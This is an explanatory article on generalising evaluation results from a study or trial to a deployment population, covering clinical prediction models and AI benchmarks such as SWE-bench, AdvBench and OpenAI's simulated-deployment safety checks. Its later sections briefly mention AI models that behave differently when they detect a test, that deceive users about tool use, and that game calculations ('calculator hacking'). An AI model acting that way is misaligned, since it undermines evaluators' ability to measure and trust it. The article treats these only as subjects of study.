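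Unlike the exponential tilt, a cap lets the shift differ in size and direction between kinds of patients, so it gives an interval instead of a single error rate. The model makes the same yes-or-no prediction for patients with the same covariates, so a cap on the shift in the odds of the outcome also caps the shift in the odds of an error. Multiplying both age groups' odds of error by e^γ gives the clinic's highest possible error rate, and dividing them by e^γ gives the lowest.

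| γ | Odds may differ by a factor of | Clinic's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 11.8% to 16.5% |
| 0.54 | 0.58 to 1.72 | 8.8% to 21.3% |

Frailty raised the older patients' error rate from 20% to 30%, a log-odds shift of 0.54. The true rate of 20% is therefore outside the interval for γ = 0.2 and inside the one for γ = 0.54.

### Comparing two models before outcomes arrive

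A hospital often wants to know which of two models is better, and an interval for the difference between them can be much narrower than the interval for either model. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, October 2026) derives such an interval for models that predict whether a patient will survive to a set time, such as five years.

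Suppose the existing model predicts 70% survival for a group of patients, the new one predicts 80%, and 80% of such patients survived in the study. With γ = 0.2, their survival at the new hospital could be anywhere from 76.6% to 83.0%. The new model's Brier score would be between 0.142 and 0.180, and the existing model's between 0.158 and 0.184. Subtracting the existing model's range from the new model's gives a difference between −0.042 and +0.022, which doesn't show which model is more accurate.

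But the subtraction paired the new model's worst survival rate with the existing model's best. Both models would be used on the same patients, so they have to be compared at the same survival rate. At 76.6%, the new model scores 0.180 and the existing model scores 0.184. At 83.0%, the scores are 0.142 and 0.158. The new model scores better at every survival rate that the cap allows, by 0.003 to 0.016.

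Choi and colleagues group patients by their pair of predictions, which is simpler than using all the covariates. But patients with the same two predictions can differ in other ways, and the mix of such patients can differ between hospitals. The cap γ therefore has to allow for differences in this mix as well as for real differences in survival between similar patients.

The simulations used studies of 100 to 500 patients, with 500 more at the new hospital, and ran each setting 1,000 times. Bounding the difference between the two models directly gave intervals about 2.5 times narrower than bounding each model separately. The existing model was better in these simulations. At γ = 0.2, the direct method correctly favoured it in 25% to 84% of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 7% to 20% for the separate method. The direct method favoured the wrong model in at most one run in 1,000.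 In the remaining runs it deferred, meaning that the data didn't support either model.

The confidence intervals around these limits were less dependable. They should contain the true limits in at least 95% of runs. They did so in 88% to 95% of runs when 30% or 50% of patients were censored (researchers lost track of them or the study ended before they died), and in 79% to 86% when 70% were censored. The simulated data matched the form of the models that the method fits, so the intervals might contain the true limits less often with real data.

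The researchers also tried the method on three pairs of real patient groups, hiding the second group's known outcomes until the comparison was finished. Two pairs were breast cancer patients and one was children with Wilms tumour, a kidney cancer. They repeated each comparison with 100 random splits of the data. At γ = 0.2, the direct method favoured the new model in 30, 11 and 8 of the 100 splits, and the separate method did so in 1, 0 and 0. Whenever the direct method chose a model, the actual outcomes favoured the same one. But the new model looked better in every comparison, so the researchers could not check on real data whether the method would wrongly favour a worse new model. In one of the Wilms tumour comparisons, the difference estimated from the actual outcomes was outside the direct interval even at γ = 0.5. The true shift may have been larger than γ = 0.5 allows, though a poorly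 fitting survival model or chance could also explain the result.

### Where a limit could come from

An analyst can't estimate γ from the clinic's covariates. Choi and colleagues suggest basing it on clinical knowledge. For example, a doctor who thinks the odds of survival could differ by a factor of up to 1.25 would use γ = 0.22. If a registry records how common the outcome is in the deployment population, the analyst can instead calculate a shift from that rate, as Steingrimsson and colleagues do with the tilt.

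The gap in deaths between the lung trial and the country shows how large a shift can be. A cap on the shift must be at least 0.62 on the log-odds scale to be consistent with both the adjusted rate of 8.7% and the recorded rate of 15.0%. The largest cap for which Choi and colleagues report results, 0.5, would allow a rate of at most 13.6%. An analyst who applies a model from a volunteer trial to the general population would need evidence beyond habit to justify a cap of 0.2.

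Another approach uses observed differences between populations to predict unobserved ones. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same social science experiments. For pairs of sites, they measured, in standard deviations, how far the covariates differed and how far the results still differed after adjusting for covariates. The remaining difference was usually no larger than the covariate difference. Intervals built on this rule reached their intended 95% coverage in most cases, while intervals that only adjusted for covariates fell short.

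The lung trial provides a rough test of the rule. Its participants differed from the NHANES sample by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, by Jin and colleagues' measure, on five yes-or-no covariates (diabetes, heart disease, high blood pressure, emphysema and some college education). Deaths within six years have a standard deviation of about 25 points in the trial, so the rule gives a range of 0.31 × 25, or nearly 8 points, on either side of the adjusted 8.7%. The recorded 15.0% falls within that range. This is one case, and the covariates and the deaths come from different surveys.

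Jin and colleagues warn against using the rule when recruitment differs between the populations. They explain the pattern by many small accidents that shift measured and unmeasured traits about equally, which is plausible when laboratories try to copy one another. But people who volunteer for a trial differ from the rest in a particular direction, because they are healthier. In the two-group example, the share of older patients differs by a full standard deviation, so the range around 14% runs from 0% to about 40%, which is too wide to be useful.

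### Whether worst cases are too wide to use

Jin and colleagues also object to worst-case limits in general, because they consider it far too pessimistic to assume that every unmeasured difference pushes the result the same way. In their data, worst-case intervals had the right coverage only when the cap was chosen using results that an analyst wouldn't normally have, and those intervals were still much wider than the ones from their rule.

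Miao, Zhao and Kang (2025), in *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization*, measure how quickly the answer changes when the same-outcome condition starts to fail, without choosing a worst case. For the clinic's error rate, this slope is the average of l(x) × (1 − l(x)) over its patients, or 0.4 × 0.0475 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.115. Each 0.1 of log-odds shift moves the error rate by a little over one point. The slope is accurate for small shifts, but for the frailty-sized shift of 0.54 it gives an upper figure of 20.2%, compared with the exact 21.3%. The slope helps researchers choose between study designs, but a clinic still has to decide how large a shift to expect.

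Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. With γ = 0.54, the clinic's error rate is between 8.8% and 21.3%. A clinic that would accept any error rate below 25% can use the model, but one that needs a rate below 15% can't tell whether the model is accurate enough. The clinic could get an interval of about the same width, without guessing γ, by checking the model's predictions against the outcomes of 100 of its own patients.

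## Do AI benchmark scores have the same problem?

AI benchmark scores have the same problem. A model's benchmark score is its accuracy on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The test items correspond to the trial's participants, and the inputs that people will send to the model are the deployment population. The covariates are whatever someone can record about an input before the model answers it, such as its subject, its length or whether it includes an image. The loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

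The people who build a benchmark choose its items, which affects the score in the same way as volunteering does in a study. By the participation identity, a benchmark with a million items can give a worse estimate of a model's accuracy than a few hundred random inputs if its builders even slightly favoured items that models get wrong. Builders also favour items that annotators agree on, which usually raises the score. Benchmarks often cover a different mix of tasks from the one users bring, which can raise or lower the score.

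### Coding tasks in benchmarks and in practice

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of real software problems. Each item gives the model a program's code and a report about it from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), bug fixes dominate this benchmark, while requests for new features dominate three other benchmarks.

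Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, scored seven models on 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. On average, the models solved 53% of the bug fixes and 41% of the feature requests, so they would score about 6 percentage points higher on a test of only bug fixes than on an even mix of the two. Part of this difference may be due to which benchmark the tasks came from.

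Real requests also contain less information than benchmark problem statements. Kim and colleagues compared 1,229 problem statements from the two benchmarks with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. A bare statement of the problem, perhaps with a link or a date, made up 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark statements. Reweighting the benchmark statements to match the real requests would give each bare statement 12.6 times the average weight and cut the effective sample size from 1,229 to about 111.

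Kim and colleagues rewrote the tasks instead. They had a language model sort the sentences of each benchmark problem by the kind of information they contain and rephrase them in a casual style. They then kept only the problem statement for about three quarters of the tasks, and included the minor details as well for the rest. The code and the tests stayed the same. All seven models solved fewer of the rewritten tasks, with drops of 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and an average drop of 6.4. The table shows the five models that scored highest on the original wording.

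| | Original wording | Realistic wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% |

MiMo V2.5 Pro moves from fourth place to second. The evidence for this change is weak, because the models' scores are close and varied by a point or two between runs. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, but the average scores imply a shift of only 1.5 points.

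They also removed one kind of information at a time, for four of the models. The casual style alone made no consistent difference. Removing the steps that reproduce a bug, the details of the user's system and the minor extras together lowered scores on bug fixes by 1.8 points. Removing the description of what the program should have done lowered them by 8.0 points. That description is therefore a strong prediction error modifier, and an analyst who matched the benchmark to real requests on tone alone would miss it.

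The 6.4-point loss reflects only the change in wording, since the tasks are still the benchmark's. It may overstate the loss for users who answer an agent's follow-up questions, because each model got a single message. The seven models also did not include the strongest ones available at the time, which may be better at guessing what a user left out.

### How far benchmark prompts are from real ones

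Safety benchmarks are further from everyday use. AdvBench and HarmBench are lists of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared them with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, one based on words and one on meaning, the benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Some of this difference is by design, since most users don't ask for anything harmful.

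Kaur measured a distance between prompts, which biases a score only if the model's loss varies with that distance. Kaur concludes only that the two benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. They could still resemble what real attackers send, but checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

If a model refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, but only for prompts like those. Most real prompts may be of a kind that AdvBench hardly contains, so the result puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless we assume some link between the benchmark and real traffic.

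A benchmark that covers every topic can mislead if it gives each topic the same number of items. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains this with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The supports stand for things the model knows, and its answers get less reliable as the gap between them widens. A test that counts every gap once therefore overstates the accuracy that users get, because their questions fall in the wide gaps more often.

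This theoretical model assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. People who have learned where an AI model fails may stop sending it those tasks, which would leave it with a larger share of tasks it does well.

### Items that models fail

A benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once they answer nearly every question correctly, so builders look for questions that models still get wrong. Suppose two models each answer 95% of 10,000 everyday questions correctly, and a builder keeps only the 500 that the older model got wrong. The older model now scores 0%. The newer one still scores 95% if its mistakes are unrelated to the older model's, but 50% if it also fails half of those 500 questions. The new benchmark can therefore understate both models' accuracy on everyday questions, and the comparison is unfair to the older one.

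In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind from 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started with questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four close variants of each question, and at least one model had to get each variant wrong at least once too. They removed any set where fewer than three of four people solved the initial question, or where questions were unclear or faulty, and dropped one variant from each remaining set.

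None of the 18 models they later scored had been on the screening panel, so none was in the position of the older model in the example. But models' mistakes overlap. Kelly and colleagues looked at sets of four related questions where at least three models had failed. On average, the most-failed question accounted for 61% of the failed attempts, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed at random within the set. So the questions the panel got wrong were probably harder than usual for the newer models too.

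The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their accuracy on unfiltered easy questions is probably higher. Kelly and colleagues did not measure it, but they state that the benchmark is not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

The benchmark's main score is much stricter than single-try accuracy. It is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a set correctly on all four attempts at each, and the five best models averaged 85.8% on it. Selection distorts a score like this more than it distorts single-try accuracy. If filtering raised the error rate per attempt from 1% to 3%, single-try accuracy would fall by 2 percentage points. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 16 attempts right would fall from 85% to 61%. Real errors cluster on particular questions, which makes the fall smaller.

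Readers can't allow for this kind of selection unless they know which models were used to screen the questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, also excludes questions that models already solved, but it doesn't name the models or the cut-off. If a screening model is also on the leaderboard, its rank may be too low.

### Items that annotators agree on

The best-studied case of benchmark selection is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test for image classifiers. Its builders gathered photographs from Flickr and other sources, showed each one with a proposed label to several paid annotators, and kept those whose label a clear majority accepted. They left out photographs that people found confusing.

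In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to build ImageNet's original test set and made a new one of 10,000 photographs. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set across a wide range of models, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain about one point of the drop.

Overfitting was one possible cause of the drop, since researchers had tuned their models against the same test photographs for nearly ten years. It should have hurt the most recent and most heavily tuned models the most, but they lost slightly less accuracy than the others. Accuracy on the new photographs was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 80% fell to about 69% and a model at 60% fell to about 46%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues suggest that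 each photograph has a difficulty and each model a skill, so harder photographs lower every model's score without changing the ranking.

To test whether difficulty was the cause, they built three test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs. All the photographs had correct labels, and the sets differed only in how much annotators had to agree on a photograph for it to be included.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of annotators who accepted the photograph | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
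| --- | --- | --- |
| Same agreement as in the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement available | 93% | +2.1 points |

The selection rule alone changed accuracy by 14 points. A classifier's score on photographs that nearly everyone can label therefore overstates its accuracy in an application that has to handle whatever photographs people take.

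The first row was still unexplained, because models did far worse on its photographs than on the original ones even though agreement was about the same (73% against 71%). In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of this discrepancy to how Recht and colleagues had measured agreement. Each measurement was partly luck because it used only about ten annotators per photograph.

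Suppose 90% of annotators accept a clear photograph and 60% accept an ambiguous one. In the original test, 90% of the photographs are clear, but only 20% are clear in the unfiltered pool of new candidates. A researcher matches original and new photographs that nine of ten annotators accepted. About 1% of the matched original photographs are ambiguous, compared with 29% of the new ones, because the new pool has many more ambiguous photographs that can get nine votes by chance. The new photographs are therefore harder on average, even though both groups have the same measured agreement.

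Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new annotators. Average agreement was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the new one, so the new photographs were more ambiguous. After they corrected for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. About 70% of the models' apparent failure came from how the photographs were selected.

The same kind of luck probably inflates the human score on *Humanity's First Exam*. People answered 80.3% of the 315 candidate questions correctly and 90.8% of the 136 that passed the filters. But Kelly and colleagues calculated the second figure from the same answers they had used to choose the questions. If 80% of people can solve a question, there is an 82% chance that at least three people in a group of four will solve it, and the groups that do this average 87.5%. New groups of four would still average 80%.

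On ImageNet, models did better on images that people agreed about, but agreement among people doesn't always make a question easier for a model. On *Humanity's First Exam*, models correctly answered 89% of the initial questions that all four people had solved, and 93% of those that three had solved. The types of question that were hard for people tended to be easy for models, and vice versa. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and models did badly at counting objects, which people find easy. Removing questions that people find hard would therefore tend to remove questions that models can answer, making the models' scores lower than their accuracy on all the questions.

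Human screening can also improve a benchmark. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) reports that software developers rejected 68.3% of the problems they checked for SWE-bench Verified because of vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. Removing unfair tests corrects the score, since they fail good solutions, but without vague descriptions the benchmark is less like real use, where most requests are short and incomplete.

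### Weighting a benchmark by the deployment mix

Someone who knows what kinds of input a model will receive can reweight a benchmark as researchers reweight a trial. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, give a formula for a deployment-weighted score:

Σ ρᵢ Yᵢ / Σ ρᵢ.

Here Yᵢ is 1 if the model answers item i correctly, and ρᵢ is the density ratio for the item's type, such as its subject or difficulty.

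The 16-attempt scores from *Humanity's First Exam* show the effect such weights can have. Suppose a company whose users mostly send text is comparing two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

| | Share of benchmark | Share of company's use | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths and algorithms | 29% | 50% | 86.6% | 93.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 13% | 30% | 74.2% | 83.7% |
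| Spatial tasks | 20% | 10% | 72.0% | 62.4% |
| Vision | 38% | 10% | 71.4% | 47.9% |
| Score with the benchmark's mix | | | 76.4% | 68.9% |
| Score with the company's mix | | | 79.9% | 82.8% |

GPT-6.1 Terra leads by 7.5 points on the benchmark, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen leads by 2.9 points when the scores are weighted. The company shouldn't rely on the 2.9-point lead, because the weights cut the effective number of question sets from 136 to about 85, and nearly a third of the weighted score comes from 18 sets on reasoning and language.

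Weighting also doesn't fix a larger problem. The benchmark includes only maths questions that some model failed, while the company's questions were not selected this way. The same-outcome condition therefore fails, and the reweighted scores are probably still too low. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that leaving out a relevant variable can bias both the weights and the outcome model, so even a doubly robust estimator can fail.

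Zhang and colleagues also address the case where an expert may be able to check only a tenth of the answers, but a second language model can grade them all cheaply, though not very reliably. Their method resembles prediction-powered inference, with the second model's grades in place of the loss model's predictions, and bias in those grades hardly biases the result. On eight benchmarks, the method made scores for particular types of item 2.7 to 11 times as efficient. They derived the deployment-weighted version mathematically but did not test it.

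The people who judge the answers can also differ between the test and real use. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats this as another form of covariate shift and proposes a correction that combines weights with imperfect automated ratings.

Reweighting requires the mix of inputs in deployment, which may be unknown for a chatbot. What a user types next depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that past conversations can't by themselves establish what users will send in future. Reweighting also cannot correct the score if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, because the same-outcome condition then fails.

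### Scoring a model on real conversations

A developer with users can skip the weights and sample their conversations at random. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for several ChatGPT models. They proceeded as follows:

1. They drew random points from recent conversations with the current model and kept everything up to the user's latest message.
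2. The new model, not yet released, wrote the next reply.
3. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After the release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates.

They also had a set of prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them, so this was again selection on failure. They covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material. When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the random sample had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The collected prompts had predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour that changed this much, the random sample was right 84% of the time. Prompts chosen for failure can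 show how a model fails, but here they were a poor guide to whether it would fail more often than the previous model.

The random sample predicted the rates themselves less well than the direction in which they changed. Most predictions were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. The worst was for a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, because many rates had barely changed.

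To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. Any gap between these replies and the real ones had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that worked differently in it. These simulation gaps accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst prediction would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5, because the new model's conversations differed from the old model's. For these releases, the change in what users sent mattered less than whether the test reproduced the conditions of use.

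Outside researchers can try the same method on public conversations. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat, a public chat dataset, were weaker but still informative.

The study's own sample was also selective, leaving out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The check after release used the same filtered traffic, so it could not show how far off the predictions were for the excluded traffic.
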